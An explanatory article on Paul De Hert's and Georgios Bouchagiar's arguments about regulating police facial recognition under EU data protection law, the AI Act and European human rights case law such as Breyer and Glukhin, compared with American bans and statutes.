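# Paul De Hert on biometric surveillance, facial recognition and the EU AI Act

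## Paul De Hert, biometric surveillance and the law already in place

Biometric surveillance means identifying or monitoring people through traits of their bodies or behaviour, such as a face, a fingerprint or a way of walking. The European Union regulates it mainly through two data protection laws of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024, all of which must respect the right to private life. Paul De Hert, a professor of privacy and criminal law in Brussels, argues that European law is too abstract for the technology it governs and that legislators should ban some uses outright. He has developed much of the argument with Georgios Bouchagiar, a researcher in law and technology.

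### Two authors and a handful of texts

De Hert studied law, philosophy and religious sciences between 1985 and 1992, then worked on policing, police cooperation and video surveillance for the rest of the 1990s. In his Tilburg University profile, *dr. Paul de Hert*, he counts himself among the first legal scholars anywhere to publish on CCTV. His 2000 doctorate compared eighteenth- and twentieth-century constitutionalism in the light of surveillance practices. Católica Law's *Paul De Hert* lists him as full professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and associate professor at Tilburg, and records a fellowship in Lisbon for 2025–26. He has sat on the scientific committee of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights since June 2023. On his appointment, he told VUB that the EU had consulted the agency about the planned AI Act.

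According to LSTS's page *Georgios Bouchagiar*, Bouchagiar holds a doctorate on surveillance and privacy from the Ionian University in Greece and works as a postdoctoral researcher at VUB. He and De Hert still write together, and VUB lists a 2026 chapter of theirs on AI-generated evidence in European criminal courts.

They make their case against the present law in a few publications. In 2016 De Hert wrote an article on bright-line rules, which state plainly what people may and may not do and leave little to case-by-case balancing. He later examined the European courts' surveillance judgments in a long study, *Article 8 ECHR compliant and foreseeable surveillance*. In *Facial Recognition, Visual and Biometric Data in the US*, De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021) searched American bills, statutes and city ordinances for models that Europe could borrow. *Visual and biometric surveillance in the EU*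 (De Hert and Bouchagiar, 2022) started from a citizens' initiative for a permanent EU ban on biometric mass surveillance. Their handbook chapter, *European Biometric Surveillance, Concrete Rules, and Uniform Enforcement* (2024), also called on regulators in different countries to enforce the law jointly.

The 2021 working paper and the March 2024 chapter discuss the AI Act as a proposal, because it became law only in the summer of 2024. De Hert commented on the adopted text that November, in a few lines of his lecture slides, *Data Protection Standards and the Use of AI for Criminal Investigation* (2024). Tilburg University also lists an online piece of October 2025, with A. Dekhuijzen, in which he returned to the human rights tests and discussed whether "necessary" means the less intrusive or the least intrusive option.

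### How face matching works

Facial recognition software first finds a face in an image and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The network has been trained on a great many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the software scores the similarity of their templates and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The operator chooses this threshold, and lowering it finds more of the people the operator is looking for but also flags more strangers by mistake.

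Verification compares one face with one template, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the photograph in the document or a phone checks a face before unlocking. Identification compares one face with every template in a database, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *p*, a police watchlist holds *N* people and the comparisons are treated as independent, a passer-by who is not on the list triggers an alert with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is roughly *Np* when that product is small. With *p* at one in a million, a list of 1,000 people and a crowd of 50,000, the police should expect about 50 false alerts. At a passport gate, the same software would accept about one impostor in a million.

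Facial recognition is also less accurate in crowds, where the images are worse. Kuhlmann (2024), in *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law*, cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which one-to-one checks reached 99.97 per cent accuracy. The best system identified 94.4 per cent of passengers at boarding gates. Among people walking through a sports venue, leading systems scored between 36 and 87 per cent, depending on camera placement. The software has improved since those tests, so the gap between settings is more informative than the scores.

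Remote biometric identification is a search of this kind carried out at a distance, without the active involvement of the people in view. Police can do it in real time, matching faces while the cameras film, or afterwards on recorded material ("post" identification). TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* reports that London's Metropolitan Police used live scanning at two large demonstrations and that the Hungarian authorities used biometric monitoring at the 2025 Pride march in Budapest. Only the Budapest case falls under EU law. According to Kuhlmann, it is more usual in the EU for a detective to run a suspect's picture, perhaps a CCTV still, against a database of known people.

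### Surveillance of everyone

De Hert and Bouchagiar worry about more than facial recognition. In 2021 they described six changes in biometric and visual surveillance. Techniques such as automated fingerprint analysis had become more precise, and DNA processing had become cheap enough to combine with other profiling tools. Authorities were using data gathered for one purpose for another, which lawyers call function creep. For example, a database built for visa applications can end up being used to fight terrorism. Phones and laptops with face and fingerprint readers had made biometric capture part of daily life. Private companies were building databases, often in partnership with the state. Finally, software that analyses how people walk, talk, cough or sleep could collect data from a distance, without their awareness or participation.

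They conclude that both the object and the target of surveillance have changed. Almost anything a body does is now worth recording, and any citizen, not only a suspect, may have to submit to monitoring for the common good. They call this surveillance "banalised", meaning that it is routine and that governments, companies and ordinary people all practise it.

This describes well what the technology permits, but it overstates what the evidence shows European police were doing. That evidence consists largely of individual examples and press reports, some of them influenced by the pandemic. Kuhlmann counted eleven EU countries using facial recognition and called most of the deployments experimental and localised, though increasing. De Hert and Bouchagiar could reply that their complaint is about timing. In the 2024 chapter they fault regulators for failing to step in before the harm occurs, and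 a legislator who waits for full adoption is too late to do so.

That chapter also sorts the field differently, by what the watcher wants to learn:

- **Remote identification.** A system matches people to a reference database without their knowledge. The chapter's main fear here is the private firm that collects faces unnoticed and passes them to the police, as the American company Clearview did.
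- **Sorting people by traits.** Software assigns people to categories such as sex, age, ethnic origin or political orientation on the basis of their biometric data, which invites discrimination that the Charter and the Convention forbid.
- **Inferring emotions or intentions.** Here the authors speak of "Orwellian fears": someone might suffer for a feeling or a thought that no law should touch.
- **Upgraded CCTV.** A sign announcing a camera made sense when the camera was simple. It offers little protection against one that, in the authors' telling, captures detailed images from miles away.

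Only remote identification clearly falls within the category of biometric data that EU law treats as most sensitive, because of how the law defines that category.

### The two data protection laws of 2016

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. Its Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* explains that a photograph counts as biometric data only once someone processes it by technical means that make identification or authentication possible. Ordinary CCTV footage is therefore personal data, but not biometric data, until an officer runs matching software over it.

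Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Its ten exceptions cover explicit consent; duties under employment and social security law; the vital interests of someone who cannot consent; the internal affairs of political, philosophical, religious or trade union bodies; data that a person has "manifestly made public"; legal claims and the work of courts; substantial public interest; health care; public health; and archiving, research and statistics.

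De Hert and Bouchagiar argue that the prohibition "might sound firm" but that its ten exceptions weaken it. That count slightly overstates the problem, since only three of the exceptions are relevant to a camera in a street. Consent can legitimise a great deal of commercial face scanning. Substantial public interest can permit any scheme that a national or EU law supports, provided the law is proportionate and contains safeguards. The third exception covers data manifestly made public, and they ask, without settling the question, whether people make their faces public in this sense by walking outdoors or posting pictures on Facebook. They also read Article 9(4), which lets states add "further conditions, including limitations", as allowing still more exceptions, though its wording points at least as naturally towards stricter national rules.

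Article 9 is narrow in another way, which supports their case more than the length of the list does. Its ban on biometric processing applies only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely, so a shop camera that guesses customers' age or mood without trying to identify them may escape it. The Article separately protects data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, so it still covers some sorting of people, but probably not guessing whether an anonymous face shows boredom or anger.

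Police work falls outside the GDPR and under its companion, the Law Enforcement Directive. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, with exceptions, while Article 10 of the Directive allows the police to do so under certain conditions. The processing must be "strictly necessary", with appropriate safeguards for the person's rights and freedoms. It must also meet one of three grounds: EU or national law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public.

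For facial recognition in public places, the first ground matters most. A directive sets a result and lets each member state write the law that achieves it, so Article 10 in effect leaves the decision about face-scanning cameras to national parliaments. How much it restrains them depends on the words "strictly necessary", which do have some force. In a Bulgarian case in January 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a state may not systematically collect biometric and genetic data from everyone accused of an intentional offence unless the authority must verify and demonstrate that the collection is strictly necessary (FRA, *CJEU Case C-205/21 / Judgement*).

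De Hert and Bouchagiar, writing before that judgment, were unimpressed by Article 10. They wrote that its "permissive terms" explain the rise of CCTV in Europe's public spaces and the interest of local police forces in facial recognition. The claim about CCTV cannot be right as it stands. Cameras had spread through European cities long before 2016, and De Hert himself was publishing on them in the 1990s, so the Directive at most left an existing practice undisturbed.

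They object more broadly that both laws are "abstract and tech-neutral", regulating data in general and hardly touching on particular devices or uses. In 2024 De Hert and Bouchagiar added that neither law mentions cameras or drones. This describes the drafting fairly, with two qualifications. The GDPR's definition of biometric data ends by giving "facial images" as an example, which the 2021 paper omits when quoting the definition. Article 35 of the GDPR also requires an impact assessment before anyone systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale, which describes camera surveillance without mentioning cameras. But neither provision settles whether police may scan a crowd, which is the gap the authors mean when they write that "a clear 'no' against facial recognition is not included".

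De Hert judges the Directive more generously in his later Luxembourg slides, crediting it with raising the level of protection and with a "granular and specific" treatment of data protection principles. But he objects that it omits the police techniques of web crawling, data mining and data matching, and barely elaborates on predictive policing beyond requiring that a law provide for it. These gaps can leave an officer without an answer about a particular tool, despite the detailed principles. He also notes that the Directive lets police handle data "in a rougher manner" than the GDPR would, because they must avoid excessive collection but need not limit it to the necessary minimum.

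The AI Act, adopted after the 2021 paper, prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions that Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Article 10 of the Directive still applies alongside the Act, as the European Commission's *Recital 94* confirms for all biometric identification by law enforcement.

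### The rights above the statutes

Two higher texts determine whether abstraction is a legal defect or merely a matter of drafting taste. One is the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 states of the Council of Europe, including every EU member. Its Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 8(2) allows a public authority to interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law", pursues a listed aim (such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime) and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies this article, usually in cases brought by individuals who have already lost in the national courts. The threshold for an interference is low. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), which De Hert and Bouchagiar cite, the Court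 held that storage of personal data by public authorities directly affects private life, whether or not anyone later uses the data.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life, and Article 8 of the Charter adds a separate right to data protection, which the Convention lacks. Under Article 52(1), any limitation of these rights must be "provided for by law" and respect the essence of the right, a core that no public interest can override. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the Charter, mostly in answer to questions from national judges. Under Article 52(3), Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning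 and scope, though EU law may protect them further.

Both texts begin by requiring a law, but neither specifies how precise that law must be. De Hert's objection to the GDPR and the Directive therefore has legal force only to the extent that the courts have read a standard of precision into that requirement.

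## How De Hert reads the legality, necessity and proportionality tests

The Strasbourg Court has read such a standard into Article 8, beginning with cases about telephone surveillance. In De Hert's account, the Court built a demanding legality test in the 1980s and later relaxed it whenever it considered the surveillance mild. How strict the test is therefore depends on how judges decide what is mild, which is hard to do for facial recognition.

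### How precise the law must be

*Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) concerned telephone tapping on a minister's warrant and the passing of dialling records to the police. The Court held that English law did not set out clearly enough how much discretion the authorities had or how they should use it. The law must make clear to citizens in what circumstances and on what conditions the police may listen to calls, though it need not let suspects predict when they will. The Court also required a legal basis for handing over the dialling records, even though they revealed less than a recorded conversation. De Hert and Malgieri (2020), in *Article 8 ECHR Compliant and Foreseeable Surveillance*, derive from this the general principle that even mild surveillance needs an adequate law.

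*Huvig v. France* (1990) said what such a law should contain. A French judge had ordered 28 hours of tapping under a provision that let investigating judges do more or less anything useful to an inquiry. The Court asked for "clear, detailed rules", especially as the technology was becoming more sophisticated, and listed what French law left out. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) it restated the list as six minimum safeguards. A statute on secret surveillance must specify:

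- the offences that can justify it;
- the categories of people the authorities may watch;
- a limit on its duration;
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
- the precautions for passing data to others;
- the circumstances in which the authorities must erase the data.

Control by a judge and notification of the person afterwards also appeared in *Huvig*, but De Hert and Malgieri class them as optional because the Court hesitated to make them compulsory.

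In *Weber and Saravia*, a German law that allowed telecommunications to be searched for catchwords, without a named suspect, satisfied all six requirements. De Hert and Malgieri acknowledge that even surveillance of a whole population can pass the legality test. A sufficiently detailed statute is enough, so any objection to the surveillance itself needs other grounds.

The lighter version of the test dates from *Uzun v. Germany* (2010). Investigators had hidden a GPS receiver in a terrorism suspect's car and logged its position once a minute. The Court reasoned that tracking a car reveals less about a person's conduct, opinions and feelings than watching or listening to the person does. It therefore accepted a law that dealt in general terms with the nature, scope and duration of the measure, the grounds for it, the responsible authorities and the available remedies. It did not check for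 rules on storing, sharing or deleting the data. It also did not require a judge's prior approval, because a criminal court could later review the tracking and exclude the evidence.

In *R.E. v. the United Kingdom* (2015), the Court explained that the deciding factor is the impact on private life, whatever the technology. De Hert and Malgieri find this satisfactory. It is hard to see a better principle, but it is difficult to apply. In *Ben Faiza v. France* (2018), which like *Uzun* involved GPS, the Court required the full set of safeguards for following a car in real time, which it considered more intrusive than obtaining location records afterwards. A facial recognition camera also reveals where someone is, but it processes biometric data and scans everyone who passes. *Ben Faiza* suggests strict treatment for live scanning. *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United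 Kingdom* (2024), a chapter on English law, objects that the European courts have never explained why one live identification should be worse than tracing someone's movements through months of recordings.

### What "necessary" means

A measure with an adequate legal basis must still be "necessary in a democratic society". In *Adding and Removing Elements of the Proportionality and Necessity Test*, De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021) identify four possible requirements in the Strasbourg Court's judgments: the measure answers a pressing social need, the state gives relevant and sufficient reasons for it, it is the least harmful way of achieving its aim, and its burden is proportionate to that aim. They find that the Court consistently applies only the last requirement. It applies the first two in some cases but not others, and very seldom asks about less harmful means.

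German and EU lawyers learn a tidier test with three steps. A measure must be suitable for its aim, be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and not impose an excessive burden. The table compares the two approaches with *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the judgment that prompted the comparison.

| Question | German and EU test | Strasbourg Court | *Breyer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pressing social need? | Not a separate step | Often asked | Yes, fighting crime |
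| Are the state's reasons relevant and sufficient? | Not a separate step | Asked when review is stricter | Not asked |
| Does the measure help? | Always a step | Sometimes asked | Yes |
| Is there a less restrictive way? | Always a step | Very seldom asked | Not asked |
| Is the burden proportionate? | Always a step | Always asked | Yes |

De Hert and Bouchagiar illustrate these frequencies with selected judgments and do not count cases. Their claim about the rarest element has wider support. In *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, De Hert (2024) cites Jonas Christoffersen, who concluded from a detailed study of the case law that the Court does not require states to choose the least restrictive measure. The Court appeared to change course in 2009, but this had no lasting effect.

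The Court examines these questions more or less strictly depending on the margin of appreciation, which is the discretion it leaves to states. An important aim such as fighting terrorism widens the margin, while a serious intrusion narrows it. Disagreement among European states also widens it, though De Hert and Bouchagiar complain that it is unclear what counts as consensus. In *Breyer*, 15 of the 34 states surveyed required telephone companies to store subscriber data, and the Court took this as a reason to give Germany a wider margin.

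### *Breyer* and the register of telephone users

Since 2004, German law had required telephone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who acquired a SIM card, including prepaid cards. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two privacy campaigners, argued that this storage violated Article 8. They lost, with one judge dissenting.

De Hert and Bouchagiar object to how the Court reasoned. The Court found the storage provision clear. Whether German law protected people against abuse is normally a question of legality, but the Court postponed it and dealt with it under necessity. There it first assessed how serious the intrusion was. It reasoned that names and addresses are less sensitive than DNA, locations or call records, so the interference was "while not trivial, of a rather limited nature", and this finding lowered the standard for the rest of the assessment.

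In reviewing storage itself, the Court checked little more than how long companies kept the data and whether they kept too much. It then turned to the rules on access, which the applicants had not challenged in Strasbourg. It was impressed by a German arrangement known as the "double door", in which one law allows the company to release the data and the authority needs another law entitling it to request them. The critics reply that this second entitlement comes from other statutes, so the Court was crediting the contested provisions with safeguards they did not contain.

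In secret surveillance cases, the Court usually looks for supervision when someone orders the measure, while it is running and after it ends. In *Breyer* it called the level of supervision important but not decisive. The Court accepted records of each retrieval, oversight by data protection authorities and the chance to complain as enough, even though nobody had to tell subscribers that an official had looked them up. For De Hert and Bouchagiar, this does not address the main issue in the case, because the Breyers objected to the taking of their data, which a complaint about later misuse does not undo.

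They accept that part of the explanation is the applicants' poor framing of their case, which gave the Court latitude. But a German ruling four months later strengthens their criticism by showing that a court can review even a mild interference strictly. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court, in a similar case, struck down one of the two access provisions on which Strasbourg had relied. It agreed that the intrusion was not especially grave, but still required a concrete danger or a suspicion of crime before officials could obtain subscriber data.

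The working paper ends with a broader concern about what it calls "identity-based surveillance". Surveillance used to be a means of controlling particular people, but the authors suspect that the newer kind is meant to make everyone identifiable, by building registers of whole populations from data that look harmless one record at a time. They give live and retrospective facial recognition as examples. Judge Ranzoni, dissenting in *Breyer*, likewise saw in the German law a "comprehensive register of all users of mobile communications".

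De Hert and Bouchagiar argue that if identification is the real goal, the Court should say so, consider how many people the measure affects and demand relevant and sufficient reasons. They call their suspicion about the goal an intuition, and *Breyer* alone cannot prove it, since a SIM register does help detectives. But the number of people affected matters even if they are wrong about the goal, because a court that considers only how revealing each record is will find almost any register harmless.

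### The same crowd, judged twice

In the earlier example, the software produces about 50 false alerts in a crowd of 50,000. If that crowd is outside a stadium, and the software spots four of the five people on the watchlist who walk past, about 50 of the roughly 54 alerts point to the wrong person.

Suppose a court regards the scan as a serious interference. It first checks the six safeguards. A general power to prevent crime fails at this stage because it does not specify who may be on the list or what happens to the images. If the statute is detailed enough, the police must give relevant and sufficient reasons for scanning this crowd on this day. A court willing to consider less harmful means would also ask why officers could not look for five people at their homes. Finally, the court would weigh 50,000 scanned faces and 50 mistaken stops against four arrests. The police might win if the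 four were planning an attack, but would be unlikely to if they had unpaid fines.

If the court regards the interference as limited and reasons as in *Breyer*, the scan passes. The computer deletes the templates of people who do not match, and a false alert delays someone for a few minutes with an officer. A general policing power, read together with data protection law, may therefore be a sufficient legal basis. The court would accept that fighting crime is a pressing social need and that the cameras help. It would allow a wide margin of appreciation because European states disagree about the technology, and it would count the right to complain to the data protection authority as a safeguard.

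The crowd and the software are the same in both versions, but the judge considered what the police did to 50,000 people as a group in the first and to each person in the second.

### *Bridges* and *Glukhin*

An English case came close to this experiment. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition in a Cardiff shopping area in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2019. According to *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, the court found the scanning no more intrusive than street CCTV, held that the police's common law powers were "amply sufficient" and did not mention the six safeguards.

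In 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed about the law. Neither the national code of practice nor the force's own policies settled who could go on a watchlist or where the police could set up the cameras. The court held that this left too much to individual officers, so the deployments were not "in accordance with the law". The judges applied the legality test much as De Hert would, though they used only two of the six safeguards.

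The ruling goes against De Hert on proportionality. The judges no longer needed to decide the question, but they held that the deployments were proportionate. They thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, and did not accept that it carried more weight because the cameras had also scanned many other people. This is the second way of judging the stadium crowd, and it means that a police force with better rules could have continued scanning.

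The European Court of Human Rights took a stricter view in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The police used facial recognition to identify him from pictures on the internet and apparently also to find him in the metro a few days later, when they arrested him. The Court called the technology highly intrusive and said that live use requires the highest level of justification. It strongly doubted the quality of the Russian law but decided the case on necessity, finding no pressing social need to use facial recognition against a peaceful demonstrator.

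*Glukhin* makes it difficult to treat live facial recognition as a limited interference like the one in *Breyer*. But the case concerned a man whom the police had singled out for protesting, and it is less relevant to the thousands of people whose faces a camera scans without keeping the data. Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, point out that the Court expressly declined to decide whether the Convention allows facial recognition in general. When they wrote, in June 2026, *Glukhin* was still the only Strasbourg judgment on the technology.

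They are more encouraged by *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about encrypted messages. They read it as recognising a core of privacy that states cannot override on national security grounds. If later judgments confirm this, courts will have a limit that applies without weighing privacy against other interests. For now, that limit rests on one judgment against a state that had already left the Convention.

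### Why a court might want to stay flexible

The same cases also give De Hert's critics good arguments. The six safeguards were developed for telephone tapping, and it would be strange to require a list of serious offences before an officer may find out who owns a lost phone. The Strasbourg Court also supervises states with very different police forces and court systems, so a rule that suits French investigating judges may make no sense where prosecutors run the inquiry. Several modest safeguards can also protect people as well as one strong one. Judges who dissented on this point in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the 2018 ruling on bulk interception, considered the safeguards together in an "overall assessment" and found the British system adequate.

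Merging legality with necessity does not always weaken protection. De Hert and Bouchagiar concede in a footnote that this has produced new safeguards, as in the 2015 *Zakharov* judgment, where the Court examined authorisation, supervision and notification together. They treat the 2018 *Big Brother Watch* ruling as one where oversight displaced foreseeability, because the Court did not require warrants to list search terms. The Grand Chamber replaced that ruling in 2021. The case note *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom* reports that the Grand Chamber found the British regime defective partly because warrant applications left out even the categories of search terms.

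*Glukhin* is the best argument for flexibility. If the Court had stopped at legality, Russia could have passed a more precise statute and continued using facial recognition in the same way. By moving to necessity, the judges condemned the use itself. But this flexibility makes the law less predictable. A legislator drafting a law on facial recognition learns from *Glukhin* only what was wrong in one extreme case, and a citizen may wait years for the next ruling.

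De Hert himself has moved some way towards the defence. In his 2024 chapter, he argues that judges like the language of structured proportionality, which makes them look expert and neutral, but do not follow the structure. Even *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the EU Court of Justice annulled a law on the mass retention of telephone and internet data, only looks like a model application. Instead of looking for a less restrictive alternative, the judges asked the easier question of whether the law was limited to what was strictly necessary. De Hert adds that courts often talk of balancing interests but automatically give some priority, above all national security.

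Yet he does not want professors to insist that judges work through every step. He writes that this "makes no sense" when only some steps affect the outcome, and that good judgment matters more than method. This is in tension with the paper on *Breyer*, which faults the Court for leaving elements out, and with the handbook chapter of the same year, in which he and Bouchagiar call on courts to balance properly. The positions are compatible if balancing properly means answering the questions that could change the result. In *Breyer*, the question of the state's reasons could have done so, because the parties' real dispute was about the purpose of the register.

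In 2021 De Hert and Bouchagiar observed that the more elements the Court examines, the stricter its review. In 2024 De Hert argues that the number of elements and the strictness of review are separate, because a judge can apply the full test leniently or a short one severely. He would therefore prefer one proportionality test with three declared levels of scrutiny: weak, intermediate and strong. He takes this model from the US Supreme Court, where the state has to justify itself at the two higher levels and the challenger carries the burden at the lowest. He suggests cautiously that this might "clear the (political) air".

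For facial recognition, the burden of proof could matter more than the label. At the lowest level, a passer-by outside the stadium would have to show that the scan was unreasonable, even though the police hold the error rates and the watchlist. At the higher levels, the police would have to produce that information. The judge would still have to choose the level, and to do so would need to know whether to count one face or 50,000.

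## The case for precise rules and outright bans

A legislator can spare judges that choice by deciding in advance which uses of facial recognition are off limits to the police. De Hert and Bouchagiar want European legislators to do this, and they treat it as a requirement of legality. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Police surveillance must rest on a law from which officers and citizens can learn plainly what the police may do.
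2. General, technology-neutral laws such as the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive do not make this plain for facial recognition.
3. Legislators must therefore write specific rules for specific uses, and some of those rules should be prohibitions.

*European Biometric Surveillance, Concrete Rules, and Uniform Enforcement* warns that laws which are "general and abstract by-design" risk violating human rights "by default". It adds that vague law also confuses regulators, but gives a weak example, a 2021 parliamentary question asking whether the Commission intended to ban automated recognition and, if so, on what grounds.

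The Strasbourg case law since *Huvig* solidly supports the first premise, at least for serious interferences. The second is weaker because the Strasbourg Court looks at all the law a police force relies on, including national statutes. The second premise therefore holds only where parliament has not made up for a vague directive with a precise statute.

The step to prohibitions is the weakest in De Hert's argument, since a detailed enough statute can pass the legality test even for mass surveillance, as in *Weber and Saravia*. Supporters of police use can also demand clear rules. Raposo (2022), in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in Europe*, also complains about the state of the law, but fears that the patchwork of rules "could undermine the lawful use" of facial recognition in criminal investigations. To justify a permanent ban, De Hert needs the further premise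 that some uses are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

### Opacity and transparency

De Hert had worked on that problem years earlier with Serge Gutwirth, a legal theorist at VUB. Their 2006 essay *Privacy, Data Protection and Law Enforcement* distinguished two ways for law to deal with power. "Opacity" tools, such as a ban on scanning crowds, keep the state out of some part of a person's life. "Transparency" tools, such as a duty to log every scan, accept that the state will act but require it to keep records, give reasons and submit to oversight. De Hert and Gutwirth associated privacy mainly with opacity and data protection mainly with transparency, and worried that the Strasbourg Court was turning Article 8 into a source of procedural rules. De Hert's later objection to *Breyer*, that a right to complain does not undo the taking of data, reflects the same concern.

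The distinction does not settle which uses should be banned. De Hert's 2016 article called for bright-line rules "that speak to us", and the 2024 chapter cites it in support of rules aimed at concrete uses and harms. The chapter also argues that in certain sensitive areas nobody should put numerical values on fundamental rights to trade them against money or security. It does not list those areas, but its fullest example is a ban on filming children in classrooms and schoolyards, because constant watching could damage their development and freedom of expression.

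There is another route to a ban, which needs no further premise. De Hert and Bouchagiar propose the starting point "no facial recognition unless there is an explicit legal basis". Their model is a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2020, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have barred federal agencies from biometric surveillance until Congress passed a law specifying:

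- who could use which system, and for what purposes;
- how long agencies could keep the results and with whom they could share them;
- minimum accuracy, including accuracy by gender, skin colour and age;
- protections for due process, free speech and equality;
- a way of enforcing all this.

The authors call this kind of ban a "directive moratorium" because it both halts a technology and guides the legislator. It follows from the legality principle, since police have no power to scan without an adequate law. But a parliament can end such a ban by passing a detailed statute. The authors also say that the Law Enforcement Directive already contains this starting point, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint that its terms are permissive. The difference is that Article 10 of the Directive accepts any authorising law with appropriate safeguards, while the American bill specified what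 the law must contain.

### Four American laws

The authors compared about fifteen American bills, statutes and ordinances. Four of them show the range.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main prohibition | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Private entities | Collecting or disclosing biometric identifiers without consent, with some exceptions for disclosure; profiting from them | Victims can sue for at least $1,000, or $5,000 if the breach was intentional or reckless |
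| Washington State, 2020 | State and local authorities | Treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause | No remedy of its own |
| Portland, 2020 | City departments; businesses in places open to the public | Using facial recognition | Victims can sue; businesses owe at least $1,000 a day |
| Baltimore, 2021 | City government; private actors | Obtaining facial recognition systems | For private actors, a fine of up to $1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both |

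Washington's rule is the most useful for policing. A software match alone does not establish probable cause, the level of suspicion American police need for an arrest, so officers must find other evidence before arresting someone the software has picked out. In the stadium example, where about 50 of 54 alerts were false, this would prevent many wrongful arrests. Washington also requires authorities to consult the public on a detailed report before they use the software, and to tell defendants about its use before trial.

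Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them. The authors therefore go too far when they write that "nothing similar or even close" to Washington's rule exists in the Directive. But an officer who glances at a match and then orders an arrest has arguably made a human decision, which would fall outside Article 11. Washington's rule would still apply, which is a good argument for precise rules.

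Portland comes closest to an outright ban. Its exceptions include unlocking a phone, detecting faces in social media applications and blurring faces in footage before release. Businesses may also use the technology where another law requires it. Baltimore had the harshest penalties. A shopkeeper could go to prison for using facial recognition, and each day of violation counted as a separate offence. But Baltimore exempted the Maryland Image Repository System, a state database, so police could still search it by face.

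### Precision, bans and remedies

In 2021, De Hert and Bouchagiar drew five lessons from the comparison, which they condensed to three in the 2024 chapter: laws should be precise, include outright bans, and combine remedies from several fields of law.

Some of their praise for American precision is misplaced. They admire a federal bill, the National Biometric Information Privacy Act, for requiring consent free of "duress or undue influence", which they consider more demanding than the GDPR. Yet the same definition accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", and the Illinois act does too. Europe was stricter in a Dutch case they cite, where the data protection authority refused to accept employees' consent to fingerprinting because of the unequal relationship. They also welcome a bill against using facial recognition to discriminate, but it covered only discrimination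 that already violated federal or state law. The Illinois rule on profit is a real addition, because it bars a company from selling people's biometric data even if they agree.

The case for better remedies is stronger. Illinois sets fixed damages, so victims don't have to prove a loss. This made it worthwhile to sue Facebook for matching faces in users' photographs without consent. The company agreed to pay $550 million, then raised this to $650 million. The authors doubt that such sums compensate anyone properly, since each claimant could expect about $300. A 2024 amendment in Illinois reduced the threat to companies, which now owe damages only once for repeatedly scanning the same person in the same way.

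They would also use criminal law. They suggest that a developer who sold cameras to schools in breach of a ban should have its criminal record permanently marked, though they do not want to treat every technology company as a suspect. A permanent record for one sale would itself need to pass a proportionality test, and they do not offer one.

### Bills that lapsed and bans that expired

Several of the American models never became law. In 2021 the authors acknowledged that the federal texts were only proposals. The 2024 chapter nevertheless describes the federal moratorium in the present tense, as though it were in force, and calls it probably the best example of its kind. The bill had lapsed in January 2021, when the Congress in which it was introduced ended.

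Other bans were temporary. California's ban on biometric surveillance through police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and Baltimore's ordinance expired at the end of 2022. New York, however, suspended biometric technology in schools in 2020, and the state's education commissioner permanently prohibited facial recognition in them in September 2023.

*We need to be bolder* (2020), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had warned that a moratorium mainly gives surveillance time to become normal. The three cases suggest that this risk depends on what happens if nobody acts. In Baltimore and California the ban ended automatically, so supporters had to win a second vote to keep it. New York's ban continued until the commissioner authorised the technology, after consulting the public and publishing a report as required.

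The American record is also more varied than the "big no" that De Hert and Bouchagiar contrast with Europe's "no, but". Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, notes that some American legislators chose bans or moratoriums while others adopted "nuanced regulations". Washington's statute is one of these regulations, and the most instructive of them for European police.

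### Can specific law keep up?

De Hert and Bouchagiar present the case for neutral law fairly. A general statute covers new devices as soon as they appear, so legislators need not draft a new text for each one. They cite the legal scholar Maria Helen Murphy, who argues that neutral law can address what people do with a technology, whereas specific law may focus on how they do it. As an example of specific law failing, they point to the US Supreme Court's 2021 ruling that Facebook's automated login alerts fell outside a 1991 statute on "automatic telephone dialing systems".

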